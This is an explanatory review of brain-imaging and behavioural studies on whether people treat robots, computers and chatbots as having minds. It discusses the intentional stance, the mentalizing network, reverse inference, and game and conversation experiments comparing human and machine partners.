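# Social Responses to Artificial Agents in the Brain and in Behaviour, and the Limits of AI Disclosure

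## How do researchers measure whether a person treats something as having a mind?

People often respond socially to robots and chatbots they know are machines. Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied these responses with questionnaires, behavioural experiments and brain scanners. They did most of the scanning before the large language models behind today's chatbots existed.

Someone who has talked to a chatbot most evenings for a month might tell a friend that it has no feelings because it is a program, but still thank it at the end of each conversation and say that she feels understood by it. Łukasik and Gut (2025), in *From robots to chatbots*, describe people turning to chatbots as coaches, companions and someone to talk to in hard times. A central question for them is why people attribute intentions and thoughts to things they know are artificial.

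When someone thanks a chatbot but tells a friend it has no feelings, there is a stated belief, a social behaviour and a brain response, which can only be observed with instruments. These can point to different conclusions about whether the person treats the chatbot as having a mind. The thanks may be a quick, unintended habit of speech that expresses no opinion about the machine. The denial may be sincere, or it may just be the answer that sounds sensible to a friend. *Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition* (Wykowska, 2020) reviewed studies of whether people attribute mental states to robots and found mixed results. It suggests that differences in how researchers measured this may partly explain why.

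### Mentalizing, the intentional stance and mind attribution

Mentalizing, also called theory of mind, means working out what another agent believes, wants or intends. The classic test uses a false belief. A mother puts milk in the fridge, someone moves it to the table while she is away, and the child has to say where she will look for it. According to Koster-Hale and Saxe (2013), in *Functional neuroimaging of theory of mind*, five-year-olds usually answer "the fridge", as adults do, while three-year-olds answer "the table", because that is where the milk is. To answer correctly, a child has to distinguish where the mother thinks the milk is from where it actually is.

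People can predict an agent's behaviour by attributing information and goals to it, without deciding whether it has a mind. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) illustrated this in *Intentional Systems* with a chess-playing computer. An opponent who takes the physical stance predicts its moves by tracing energy through the circuits, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. An opponent who takes the design stance follows the program and assumes that it runs as written. Dennett thought that the best machines of 1971 were already too complex for either approach. An opponent can instead take the intentional stance, which means assuming that the computer has certain information and goals, then working out the most rational move given both.

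Dennett stated explicitly that using the strategy does not require claiming that the computer really has beliefs. The choice of stance is practical, and the same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the machine and the physical stance when repairing it, without contradiction. In *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), he again counted anything whose behaviour people can predict from the intentional stance as an intentional system, whatever is inside it.

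Researchers who borrowed the term "intentional stance" from Dennett have often narrowed it. Wykowska ties the stance to treating an agent as capable of having mental states. Datteri, Chaminade and Romano (2022), in *Going Beyond the "Synthetic Method"*, credit Dennett with the view that people do not take the stance toward robots, since robots have no intentions. That view is hard to reconcile with Dennett's example of the chess computer. Abu-Akel, Apperly and colleagues (2020), in *Re-imaging the intentional stance*, argue that the stance fits any rational agent and that treating humans as its special target misdescribes the theory, which is the reading the 1971 paper suggests. On their reading, a user who predicts a chatbot's next answer by considering what it is "trying" to do has taken the intentional stance without yet crediting the chatbot with an inner life.

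Mind attribution is a judgment, stated or inferred, that something can think, plan or feel. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) studied these judgments in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, using 2,399 completed online surveys. Respondents compared thirteen characters two at a time, including an infant, a family dog, a man in a persistent vegetative state, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. In most surveys, they compared the characters on one of eighteen mental capacities, such as the capacity to feel pain. The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups capacities whose ratings rise and fall together, and found two dimensions, experience and agency. Experience included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, consciousness and joy. Agency consisted of self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought.

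God, for example, scored high on agency and low on experience. According to *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, a 2026 paper on intimacy and trust, people typically see machines in a similar way, as having some agency but lacking experience. The two dimensions were also linked to different moral judgments. How much a character deserved punishment for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with its agency and 0.22 with its experience. Reluctance to harm a character correlated at 0.85 with its experience and 0.26 with its agency.

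This makes the evening user less puzzling. In the survey, emotion recognition was part of agency, along with thought and communication, so she can believe without contradiction that the chatbot understands what she feels and that it feels nothing.

The survey has limits as a measure. Experience accounted for 88% of the variance in the ratings and agency for 8%, so the ratings varied mostly along one dimension, from less mind to more. Respondents also made their comparisons on a website, with no robot present. A comparison can show that people think a robot is less able to feel pain than a dog, but not whether they think the robot can feel any pain at all. Other researchers infer whether people attribute a mind to something from how they explain its behaviour. The Intentional Stance Questionnaire, which Wykowska describes, records whether participants explain an agent's actions in mentalistic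 or mechanistic terms. Participants leaned toward mechanistic terms for a robot, though mentalistic ones were not uncommon. Mentalistic wording alone is weak evidence that people attribute a mind, because they also say a printer "wants" paper.

### The mentalizing network

Koster-Hale and Saxe counted well over 400 imaging papers on mentalizing by 2013, whereas a review in 2000 had found four. The experiments used stories, cartoons, moving triangles, moral dilemmas and a virtual taxi ride through London, and their results converged on the same small group of brain regions.

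The temporoparietal junction (TPJ) lies on each side of the head, above and behind the ear, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. The right TPJ has the closest link to reasoning about beliefs. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites evidence that patterns of activity there differ when people think about accidental and about intentional harm, and that brief magnetic disruption of the region reduces the role of beliefs in people's moral judgments. The disruption result is especially informative because it can show that a task depends on the region, not only that the region is active during the task, which is all a scan can show.

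The medial prefrontal cortex (mPFC), on the inner surfaces of the frontal lobes, is less specialised. Its activity also peaks when people reflect on themselves, when they lie in the scanner with nothing to do, and at the climax of a film. Researchers still dispute how these functions are related. The precuneus, on the inner surface of the parietal lobe toward the back of the head, also takes part in memory and mental imagery. A 2026 paper, *Human brain network for reading the mind from the eyes*, still names the TPJ, mPFC and precuneus as the key nodes, based on many meta-analyses. Other maps add the superior temporal sulcus, a long groove next to the TPJ, and the temporal poles at the front of the temporal lobes.

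The position of these regions varies from person to person, so researchers often begin with a localizer, a short task that finds them in each participant. The usual one uses stories about false beliefs. Dufour, Redcay and colleagues (2013), in *Similar Brain Activation during False Belief Tasks*, pooled eight years of data from this task, covering 462 neurotypical adults. In one story, Sarah puts her shoes under her dress and goes out, and her sister borrows them and later leaves them under Sarah's bed. In a control story, Sargent paints a riverbank, and years later a dam floods it. Sarah's belief about her shoes and Sargent's painting are both out of date, but only the belief is a mental state.

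The analysis subtracts activity during the control stories from activity during the belief stories. Within each of seven search zones, Dufour and colleagues looked for clusters of voxels, the small blocks that make up a brain image, where activity clearly differed between the two kinds of story. They kept each participant's strongest voxel and its qualifying neighbours within 9 millimetres. A researcher can then check whether the same patch of that person's cortex responds during another task, such as a game against a computer.

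The strength of the response does not measure how well someone mentalizes. Dufour and colleagues also scanned 31 autistic adults, who had shown difficulty mentalizing in a moral judgment task, and found no difference from the neurotypical group in the size, location or strength of activity.

The map also depends on the task used to produce it. Schurz and Perner (2015), in *An evaluation of neurocognitive models of theory of mind*, compared six kinds of mentalizing task and found that only the rear part of the TPJ and the upper part of the mPFC were active in all six. *Validating the Why/How contrast for functional MRI studies of Theory of Mind* describes a task that contrasts questions about why a person is doing something with questions about how, and this task activates a network largely distinct from that of the false-belief localizer. In strategic games, one of Schurz and Perner's six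 kinds, the standard comparison subtracts activity during play against a computer from activity during play against a human, which assumes that players do not treat the computer as having a mind. Researchers who want to know whether people mentalize about machines should therefore locate the network with a task that does not make this assumption, such as the false-belief stories.

### What the instruments record

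None of the three common methods records thoughts, and two do not record the activity of neurons directly. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen. Active tissue draws in more oxygenated blood, and the signal peaks roughly five seconds after the triggering event. Abu-Akel and colleagues used fairly typical settings, imaging the whole brain every 2.5 seconds in cubes 3 millimetres wide. This spatial detail is enough to distinguish the TPJ from neighbouring regions, but the timing is much too slow to separate a first impression from later thoughts. Participants also have to lie still in a narrow, noisy tube, which makes it hard to study how people respond to meeting a robot.

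Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) measures the same blood response by shining light through the scalp. Participants can wear the cap while sitting up, face to face with a partner. The device takes several readings a second, but the blood response is still slow, and fNIRS locates activity only to within two or three centimetres. The light reaches only the outer layer of the brain, so fNIRS can measure activity in the TPJ but not in the precuneus or much of the mPFC.

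Electroencephalography (EEG) records the voltage that large groups of neurons produce at the scalp when they are active together. It tracks this activity to the millisecond, so researchers can use it to study how early a robot's face or gaze affects brain activity. The skull blurs the signal, so EEG gives only a rough idea of where in the brain the activity arose.

### Changing only what people believe about the partner

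In a belief manipulation, experimenters keep a partner's behaviour the same and change only what they tell participants about the partner. This isolates the effect of participants' beliefs about what the partner is. Otherwise, if a brain responds differently to a person and to a robot, the cause could also be the face, the voice, the timing of the replies or the partner's skill.

Abu-Akel and colleagues had 24 students play rock, paper, scissors in a brain scanner against four supposed opponents: a professional human player, a person following a fixed script, an intelligent program that analysed their strategy, and a computer following a script. In fact every opponent was the same program, choosing at random. To make the supposed humans convincing, the experimenters had them fail to respond on 3% of moves. In interviews afterwards, no participant voiced doubt about the opponents' identities.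 Datteri and colleagues conclude that in game experiments with this kind of control, participants' beliefs about the agent explain the differences in brain activity, because the agent itself stays the same.

The design has four opponents because the older comparison, with two, varied two things at once. Experimenters typically compared playing against a human who was trying to win with playing against a computer that followed simple rules. Abu-Akel and colleagues pointed out that these opponents differ both in being human and in having intentions, so researchers cannot tell from the scan which of these mattered. Any description of a partner can similarly lead participants to form beliefs the experimenters did not plan for, about its skill, its effort or whether it cares about the result.

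Before large language models, no program could pass for a human in open conversation, so experimenters used the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a hidden person controls the machine. In an fMRI experiment that Datteri and colleagues describe, participants talked either with a person or with a robotic head that they believed to be autonomous. The same person was speaking in both cases. The experiment is less tightly controlled than one using rock, paper, scissors, in which a random program can pass for a human player. A robotic head looks nothing like a human face, so the two conditions differed in what participants saw as well as in what they believed. The hidden person also made the robot more capable than real robots of the time, so the results concern people's reactions to what they took for a machine and may not apply to the machines they could actually have met.

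### From an active region to a mental process

Suppose the right TPJ becomes active while someone chats with a chatbot. It is tempting to conclude that she was mentalizing. In 2006 the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, described this kind of step, from an active region back to a mental process, as reverse inference. As a matter of logic it is a fallacy. That mentalizing activates the TPJ does not mean that nothing else does. It can still count as evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. Write M for "she was mentalizing" and A for "the region was active":

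P(M | A) = P(A | M) × P(M) ÷ [P(A | M) × P(M) + P(A | not M) × P(not M)]

In this invented example, a researcher thinks before the scan that the user is as likely to mentalize as not, so P(M) is 0.5. The region is active in 80% of cases in which people mentalize. If it is active in only 10% of cases in which they do not, a scan that shows activity raises the probability that the user is mentalizing to 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.05), or 89%. If it is active in 60% of those other cases, the same scan raises the probability only to 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.30), or 57%. For a more sceptical researcher, who starts at 20%, the results are 67% and 25%.

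| Probability of mentalizing before the scan | After the scan, if the region is active in 10% of other cases | After the scan, if the region is active in 60% of other cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 57% |
| 20% | 67% | 25% |

A lack of activity in a brain region is also imperfect evidence that a person is not mentalizing. If the starting probability of mentalizing is 50%, finding no activity lowers it to 18% when the region responds selectively to mentalizing, but only to 33% when the region is active during many kinds of tasks.

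Poldrack did the calculation with real data for Broca's area, a region long associated with language. In a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons, the area was active in 19% of the comparisons that involved language and 8% of the rest. If the probability of language processing is initially 0.5, activity in the area raises it to 0.69, which is weak evidence by the usual convention.

Researchers have long disputed whether the right temporoparietal junction (TPJ) responds selectively to mentalizing or to a wider range of tasks. It also responds when something unexpected pulls a person's attention to a new place. Attention is therefore a rival explanation for results in studies of machines, because people may pay more attention to a partner they believe is human. Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2009), in *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of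 Mind*, used high-resolution scans to argue that mentalizing and attention occupy neighbouring but separate areas. Igelström, Webb and colleagues (2016), in *Topographical Organization of Attentional, Social, and Memory Processes*, gave people five tasks and found that one part of the right TPJ was active in all five, while other parts were specific to attention or to attributing beliefs. A 2025 paper, *Unveiling the Role of Theory of Mind*, describes the debate as still open and cites a meta-analysis in which the rear part of the region appears to serve mentalizing alone and the front part both mentalizing and attention.

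Brain activity supports a claim about mentalizing far better when it peaks in the rear TPJ, inside a patch that already responded to the false-belief stories in the same person, than when it falls somewhere in the wider junction. Poldrack found a similar effect around Broca's area, where activity in a cube 4 millimetres wide gave more than twice as much evidence as activity in one 40 millimetres wide. He also recommended using evidence from behaviour to raise the starting probability. A scan of the evening user would be stronger evidence of mentalizing if she had also explained the chatbot's answers by what it wanted.

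### What "disclosure" means

Outside the laboratory, the closest equivalent to a belief manipulation is a notice that tells people what they are dealing with. An AI-identity label only identifies the partner as an AI or the content as AI-generated. A reminder repeats that label during use. The evening user already accepts this information, so if a label changes her behaviour, it must do so by some means other than informing her. An intent disclosure also states what the system's instructions are meant to achieve with the user, such as selling her a subscription.

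Trust calibration is how closely people's trust in a system, or their reliance on it, matches its reliability in each case. Trust is an attitude, and reliance means acting on the system's output.

Here, "disclosure" means revealing that a partner is an AI. Psychologists also use the word for revealing private things about oneself, which chatbot users often do.

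## Does the mentalizing network respond to a machine opponent in a game?

Researchers have mostly studied this question with simple games. A player in a scanner sees little more than moves and scores, so researchers can easily vary what the player believes about the opponent. Four experiments published between 2002 and 2020 had different results, partly because the researchers told players different things about the machine.

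Gallagher, Jack and colleagues (2002), in *Imaging the Intentional Stance in a Competitive Game*, had volunteers play rock, paper, scissors in a positron emission tomography (PET) scanner, which measures blood flow with a radioactive tracer. The volunteers believed they were playing against the experimenter in some runs and against a computer in others. During the scans, both opponents' moves came from a random sequence. Only the anterior paracingulate cortex, a part of the mPFC, was more active when volunteers believed they were playing against the experimenter. Activity in the TPJ did not differ between the two conditions.

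According to *The role of social cognition in decision making*, a 2008 review, the computer in this experiment supposedly followed simple, predetermined rules. *How do we think machines think?* (Chaminade, Rosset and colleagues, 2012), which adapted the game, adds that this was partly true, since only ten of the 30 rounds in each run were fully random. *The Neuroscience of Human and Artificial Intelligence Presence* (Harris, 2024), a review of brain imaging studies that compare human and AI partners, reports that players' descriptions of the computer ranged from a correct account of its strategy to "baffling". The experiment therefore compared a person who was trying to win with a machine that was applying a formula. A player who has worked out an opponent's formula doesn't need to consider what the opponent intends, whether it is a person or a machine.

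### Partners that look more and more human

Krach, Hegel and colleagues (2008), in *Can Machines Think?*, used a series of partners instead of a single computer. They scanned 20 men (mean age 24.5) with fMRI while the men played a version of the prisoner's dilemma. In the standard game, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

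Under the game's unusual payoffs, two cooperators earned 20 points each and two defectors earned nothing. If one player defected and the other cooperated, the defector earned 20 and the cooperator 10. Defecting therefore never earned a player more points than cooperating, but it was the only way to beat the other player. The instructions told the men both to reach a high score and to win. The researchers wanted this conflict because it gave players a reason to think about what their partner would do next.

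Each man first sat across a table from four partners and practised against them: an ordinary laptop, a pair of Lego arms that could only press keys, a robot called BARTHOC Jr. and a male researcher. BARTHOC Jr. had an upper body like a five-year-old child's and a face with a moving jaw, eyes and eyebrows. Every partner's choices were random, but a fake cable ran between the computers and, according to questionnaires, all 20 men believed they had played against these partners.

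Activity in the mPFC and the right TPJ rose from the computer to the Lego robot to BARTHOC Jr. to the man. No region showed the opposite pattern. But the male participants defected on about 60% of moves against every partner and took equally long to decide. Some talked to BARTHOC Jr. or insulted it during practice, and some waved at it after the scan. None of them did this with the Lego robot or the laptop.

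Playing against any of the partners, including the laptop, activated the precuneus and an area that the researchers assigned to the right TPJ, compared with a control task in which the men alternately pressed two buttons. This is weak evidence that the men were mentalizing about the laptop. The control task involved no decisions, so keeping track of points and choices could explain the activity. For the laptop, the strongest activity in the area assigned to the TPJ was also in the superior parietal lobule, which lies above the TPJ.

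Krach and colleagues assumed the ranking of human-likeness without measuring it. They wrote that no method for measuring it had yet been reported, and afterwards they asked the men to rate only the two robots for human-likeness. BARTHOC Jr. scored much higher than the Lego robot, which supports one step in the ranking. The analysis also coded the partners as 1, 2, 3 and 4, which treats the step from a laptop to Lego arms as equal to the step from a childlike robot to a man.

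Even if the ranking is right, activity may have risen with how much strategy the men expected from each partner, rather than with its human-likeness. The men rated the more human-looking partners as more intelligent and more fun to play against. They also thought BARTHOC Jr. competed harder than the Lego robot or the laptop, and about as hard as the man. Krach and colleagues had not told them how any of the machines chose its moves, so the men seem to have guessed from appearance.

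*Beyond human-likeness* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants played rock, paper, scissors against a human, a humanoid robot, a machine-like robot and a computer. The machine-like robot had a forklift instead of arms, but it had expressive pixel eyes and could move around on the table. The humanoid had arms and a head, but its eyes were two lights that could only flash. When participants attributed mental states to the robots, how social a robot seemed appeared to matter more than how human it looked, so a single scale of human-likeness may be a poor way to order machines.

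### A robot said to be intelligent

Chaminade and colleagues told players that a robot opponent had a strategy. They recruited 19 male students, aged about 21 on average, and analysed the fMRI scans of 18. Before the scan, the students visited a room with their three opponents for rock, paper, scissors: the experimenter, a small humanoid robot and a computer. The experimenter supposedly played as people usually do, and the robot supposedly ran an artificial intelligence that used the results of earlier games to try to win. The researchers described the computer as a random number generator that no strategy could beat, and they encouraged the students to look for ways to beat the other two.

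A script determined the results, so wins and losses were the same against every opponent. Each round of five games began and ended with short videos, which the students believed were live. The experimenter's face reacted to the score, the robot raised or lowered its arms, and the computer displayed a number.

The right mPFC, the right TPJ, the precuneus and several other regions were more active when participants played against the human than when they played against the random computer. No difference between playing the robot and playing the random computer passed the same statistical threshold. In a direct comparison of the human and the robot, only activity in the right TPJ differed.

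The researchers then examined the regions that had responded differently to the human and the random computer. In the precuneus and several areas that support attention and planning, activity against the robot fell between activity against the human and against the random computer. In the mPFC and the right TPJ, activity against the robot did not differ significantly from activity against the random computer (p = 0.105 and 0.207). The researchers concluded that people mentalize only about mental states, not about a machine's hidden computations.

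This conclusion is stronger than the data allow. A p-value of 0.105 means that if the robot and the random computer had the same effect, about one experiment in ten would still show a difference at least this large. With 18 participants, the result is compatible with either no response or a modest response to the robot's supposed intelligence. The conclusion also depends on which regions are counted as part of the mentalizing network. Chaminade and colleagues treated the precuneus as a working-memory region, but many maps of the network include it, and it responded more to the robot than to the random computer.

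The researchers suggested that the students may also have had no clear picture of how an artificial intelligence worked in 2012, whereas people understand minds and chance from everyday life. In questionnaires from 12 of the students, they reported more confidence in their own strategy against the human than against the random computer, and their confidence against the robot did not differ clearly from either.

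The difference in right TPJ activity between the human and the robot is better supported, because it appeared in a whole-brain analysis. Harris reports that in 2015 the same group again found more activity there for a human than for a robot that supposedly had intentions, this time also in the mPFC and precuneus.

### Why an active human and a scripted computer are a poor comparison

Abu-Akel and colleagues objected that the older comparison varied humanness and intentionality together. A two-by-two table illustrates the problem, using invented numbers for activity in one brain region, in arbitrary units.

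| Supposed opponent | Follows a script | Competes actively | Increase when active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| Human | 11 | 17 | 6 |
| Increase when human | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A simple linear model describes the four cells. Let A be 1 if the player believes the opponent is actively competing and 0 if the player believes it is following a script. Let H be 1 for a supposed human and 0 for a supposed computer. Then:

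activity = 10 + 4 × A + 1 × H + 2 × (A × H)

The 4 is the effect of intentionality when the opponent is a computer, and the 1 is the effect of humanness when the opponent follows a script. The 2 is the interaction, which is added only when the opponent is both human and active.

The older experiments compared the active human with the scripted computer. In the table, that difference is 17 − 10 = 7, which is 4 + 1 + 2. A researcher who sees only the 7 cannot recover the three parts. If the region responded only to whether the opponent was human, and not to whether it was competing, the cells could be 10 and 10 for the computer and 17 and 17 for the human, and the difference would still be 7.

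Comparisons with a computer that supposedly plays at random have the same problem because, as Harris points out, such an opponent turns a game of strategy into a game of luck. Chaminade and colleagues avoided part of the problem by including a robot with a strategy, so competition was roughly as active against the robot as against the human. But they had no human who followed a script, and their two machines differed in body as well as in supposed intelligence.

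### An experiment with all four opponents

Abu-Akel and colleagues covered every cell of the table with four supposed opponents, two active and two scripted. All four were really the same random program. Each of the 24 students (19 women and 5 men) played 50 rounds against each opponent, in blocks of ten. On-screen instructions named the opponent before each block. To motivate the students, the researchers offered a £10 prize for the best overall performance.

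The researchers calculated two main effects. A main effect is the average difference that one factor makes across both levels of the other. In the invented table, the main effect of intentionality is 5 (the average of 4 and 6) and the main effect of humanness is 2 (the average of 1 and 3).

Opponents that supposedly competed actively produced more activity than scripted ones (the intentionality effect) in the TPJ on both sides, the precuneus, the anterior paracingulate cortex and the right temporal pole. Supposed humans produced more activity than supposed computers (the humanness effect) only in the right TPJ and the anterior paracingulate cortex. The humanness effect was also statistically weaker, with peak Z values of 3.3 and 3.4, compared with 3.9 to 5.2 for intentionality in the network's regions. Z values show how far a signal stands out from the noise and don't directly measure the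 size of an effect, but they are easier to compare here because the same people played the same number of rounds in both comparisons.

The students also read false-belief stories in the scanner as a localizer for mentalizing regions. The intentionality effect overlapped with the response to the stories in the left and right TPJ and in the paracingulate cortex. The humanness effect overlapped with it only near the paracingulate cortex. The overlap makes mentalizing a more plausible explanation for the intentionality effect than location alone would, because activity in a region can reflect more than one mental process.

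Abu-Akel and colleagues concluded that people use the same brain mechanisms to mentalize about any thinking opponent, human or not. However, they did not report a separate comparison between the active and the scripted computer. They based their conclusion on the main effect of intentionality, which averages across human and computer opponents, and on the lack of any interaction within the mentalizing network.

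The researchers detected a clear main effect of active competition in the network but no interaction with the type of opponent, which suggests that competing actively against the computer also increased activity. Suppose competing actively had added 6 units of activity against a human and none against a computer. The main effect depends on the sum of these increases and the interaction on the difference between them. Both would be 6, so if the two measures were about equally noisy, the interaction would be as easy to detect as the main effect. The size of the computer's contribution is uncertain. If the increases were 6 for the human and 3 for the computer, the sum would be 9 and the difference only 3, and an experiment with 24 people could easily miss an interaction that small.

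The intentionality effect could instead reflect how skilled the opponent seemed. A professional player and a program that analyses strategy both sound more skilled than someone reading moves off a script, and players may concentrate harder against a skilled opponent and remember more of its earlier moves. Abu-Akel and colleagues partly accept this, suggesting that the right TPJ and anterior paracingulate cortex are enough for thinking about someone's mental states, while the other regions help people use those thoughts, for example by drawing on memory. In the right TPJ, humanness affected only the rear part, the angular gyrus, whereas intentionality also affected an area further forward that other researchers have linked to shifts of attention.

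The students' success in the game doesn't show what they were doing, because nobody can outplay a random program, and they won about equally often against all four opponents. A player's pattern of choices can be more informative. In the fMRI study *Task-dependent increases and decreases of BOLD signal in theory of mind* (2026), players' choices suggested that they were modelling their opponent, even though a program had fixed the outcomes beforehand. The upper mPFC, right angular gyrus and precuneus were more active during the game than during a control task in which players only selected figures. However, according to the paper, the game also differed from the control task in its social setting and in what players saw.

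One effect appeared outside the mentalizing network. The left frontal pole responded more when people played against an active computer or a scripted human than against a scripted computer or an active human. Abu-Akel and colleagues suggest that people by default expect intentions from humans and not from computers, and that this region helps them override the default. This is a reasonable guess, since other studies link the region to suppressing distractions. The researchers had named two possible signs of such a default in advance, either an especially large response to an active human or extra effort when players had to override it. The result fits the second, but they had not predicted which region would show it, and they inferred the effort from the region's location.

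### Is the network tuned to humans?

The mentalizing network may be specialised for other people and respond to machines only so far as they resemble people. The rise in activity across Krach and colleagues' four partners and the stronger response to a human than to an intelligent robot in Chaminade and colleagues' experiment both fit this interpretation. Ge and Han (2008), in *Distinct Neurocognitive Strategies for Comprehensions of Human and Artificial Intelligence*, provide evidence from outside competitive games. They scanned people who were working out how a human or a computer had reasoned. Activity rose in the precuneus and fell in the lower mPFC only when the reasoner was human.

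Alternatively, the network may respond to any agent whose choices seem worth predicting. Human opponents would then produce a stronger response in most experiments because people expect humans to have reasons for what they do, and because experimenters told players that the computer was random or followed fixed rules. This would explain the result from Abu-Akel and colleagues, whose computer opponent supposedly thought about how to win. The gradual rise that Krach and colleagues found also fits, because the men credited the more human-looking partners with more intelligence.

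Neither reading explains all the results. If activity depended only on how useful it was to predict an opponent, playing a person who read moves from a script would produce no more of it than playing a computer that did the same, and playing a professional would produce no more than playing an equally capable program. But Abu-Akel and colleagues found more activity overall for human opponents than for computers. They attribute this to spontaneous mentalizing, in which the presence of a person prompts players to think about that person's mind even when this doesn't help in the game. They also considered whether players, who never saw their opponents move, were simulating the movements of a human body, but found no extra activity in the motor areas that such simulation usually involves.

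If the network responded only to humans, its response should not depend on whether a computer is supposedly analysing the player's strategy. The evidence suggests that it does, and that this probably matters more than whether the opponent is human. That ranking is a reasonable working conclusion, but it comes from a single experiment with 24 students and could change. Chaminade and colleagues' weak result for the robot is not a strong objection, because their experiment was smaller and used a stricter statistical threshold. Their participants may also have doubted that a small robot with three arm movements could work out how they were playing.

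A better test would use machine opponents that are worth trying to predict. Random or scripted results keep the opponents identical, but they also make it impossible for players to work out how an opponent thinks. *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* (2026) uses artificial opponents with a fixed depth of reasoning. In models of this kind, a level-0 player does not reason about the other player, a level-1 player responds to what a level-0 player would do, and a level-2 player responds to a level-1 player. The opponents learn and make occasional errors, much as human players do, and participants have to work out how sophisticated each one is. Combining such opponents with the four descriptions that Abu-Akel and colleagues used would show whether believing an opponent is human still matters when players can work out how it reasons.

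### Human and AI partners in other games

Harris reviewed a much wider set of imaging studies that compared responses to humans and to AI. The review uses "AI" broadly, for anything from a lottery run by a computer to a humanoid robot. Of its 30 studies of decision making, 28 reported at least one region more active for human partners, and only three reported regions more active for AI. About half of the 30 studies reported more activity for humans in some part of the mPFC, and eight reported it in the TPJ.

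The results varied with the game:

| Game | What the player has to judge | Result for human compared with AI partners |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game | Whether a partner will return part of an investment | Few differences. One study found more mPFC activity only in the more trusting half of its players, and two others found no difference |
| Ultimatum game | Whether to reject an unfair split, leaving both sides with nothing | Players rejected unfair human offers more often, with more activity in the insula, a region involved in sensing the body |
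| Poker | Whether the partner is bluffing | More TPJ activity in one study. In two studies, the partner's earlier behaviour affected players' bluffing more when the partner was human |
| Penalty shot | Where the goalkeeper will move | More TPJ activity, although the computer imitated human play |

The 2020 penalty shot study suggests that whether an opponent is human can still make a difference when the machine behaves much like a person. The trust game shows that this difference does not always appear, even in a task that seems to call for judging another person's character.

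Harris concludes that the presence of a human engages brain systems well beyond the mentalizing network, including those for reward and for awareness of the body, even when researchers control for agency and intentionality. The evidence for such a broad response is convincing, but the claim that it persists under these controls is less so, because in many of the studies researchers told players that the AI was random, a lottery or simply "a computer". Harris acknowledges that this can change the nature of the task. The review also does not include the experiment by Abu-Akel and colleagues, which varied intentionality separately from humanness. Most of the differences the review reports could therefore combine the effects of intentionality and humanness in unknown proportions.

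Results were more mixed in studies of social perception, in which people mostly watched or listened to others rather than playing against them. Nine of the 15 in the review reported regions that were more active for AI than for humans. The AI in these studies was usually a robot or an animated figure with a visible body, whereas in the games it was usually a computer without one. Part of the extra activity may be a response to the AI's unfamiliar appearance. In one experiment, people who watched a robot interact with a human showed more activity in the mPFC and precuneus than people who watched two humans, but less in the left TPJ. They also found the scenes with the robot more eerie and less believable.

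Harris reviewed studies from two decades and treated them together, although the machines and the public's experience of them changed greatly over that time. Harris searched the literature in the first week of October 2022, almost two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Players in most of these experiments had never used a machine that could explain its own moves, so their scans reveal little about how someone who talks to a chatbot every day would respond to an AI opponent.

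## What happens in the brain when people converse with a robot or chatbot?

People have more to respond to in a conversation than in a game, including a voice, a face, pauses and a topic, and each of these can differ between a person and a machine. Most of the imaging evidence on talking with robots comes from one set of recordings that a group in Marseille made before chatbots based on large language models were widely used.

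### Live conversations with a person and a robotic head

In *Brain activity during reciprocal social interaction investigated using conversational robots as control condition*, Rauchbauer, Nazarian and colleagues (2019) scanned people with fMRI during live, one-minute conversations with a person or a robotic head. To hide the study's purpose, they told participants that an advertiser wanted to know whether two people could work out a campaign's message just by discussing its pictures. According to *Causal Analysis of Activity in Social Brain Areas During Human-Agent Conversation*, which used the same recordings, the pictures showed rotten fruit or fruit disguised as superheroes. The human partner was a member of the research team posing as a fellow participant.

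Chaminade and Spatola (2022), in *Perceived facial happiness during conversation correlates with insular and hypothalamus activity for humans, not robots*, add that the robot had a projected face and resembled the human partner in appearance, voice and accessories. The human partner secretly worked the robot from a tablet, choosing pre-written answers that a speech synthesizer read out. Datteri and colleagues cite this experiment as an example of the Wizard of Oz method. Some answers fitted almost any question ("maybe", "I do not know"), while others described a picture or guessed at the purpose of the campaign. The robot's facial movements were mostly random. Each participant spent twelve minutes in total with each partner, alternating between them and watching a live video of whichever one was talking.

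The researchers expected two sets of regions to respond only to the person. They took activity in the TPJ and mPFC as a sign of mentalizing, and activity in the hypothalamus and amygdala, two small structures deep in the brain, as a sign of social motivation, which includes the enjoyment of company. In the 21 participants they analysed, the TPJ, hypothalamus and amygdala responded more to the person than to the robot. The mPFC did not, although in games it often responded differently to human and computer opponents. Perhaps people discussing pictures of fruit had little reason to work out what their partner would do next.

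The French research agency CNRS announced the result under the title *Speaking with a robot is not as pleasant as talking to a human*. The scans are weak evidence for that claim, though it may well be true. Inferring pleasure from activity in the hypothalamus and amygdala is a reverse inference, and both regions also help regulate basic bodily functions.

The scans also do not isolate the effect of believing that a partner is human, because the human and the robot differed in other ways. The researcher could say anything, in a natural voice and with a face that reacted to the conversation, while the robot could give only a fixed set of answers.

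### Listening, speaking and taking a turn

The Marseille group made its recordings public, and other researchers have used them to study which parts of a conversation produce the difference. In *Domain‐specific and domain‐general neural network engagement during human–robot interactions*, Hogenhuis and Hortensius (2022) separated listening from speaking in an exploratory analysis of 22 participants. Listening to the robot produced more activity than listening to the human in the language network and in the network for perceiving other people. Activity in the mentalizing network did not differ between the two partners, and neither did the connections within and between networks. They concluded that the brain distinguishes a robot from a person at the level of perception rather than higher thought.

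In *Investigating Conversational Dynamics in Human-Robot Interaction with fMRI*, Torubarova, Arvidsson and colleagues (2023) compared brain activity while people conversed with a human and with a robot. The human's utterances lasted 2.09 seconds on average and the robot's 1.27 seconds, which could have distorted the comparison. The researchers therefore analysed the data from 23 participants twice, first with the real durations and then treating every utterance as 600 milliseconds long. In both analyses, listening to the robot produced more activity than listening to the human in Heschl's gyrus, where sound first reaches the cortex, and in nearby auditory areas. No region responded more to listening to the human, and there were no differences while participants were speaking.

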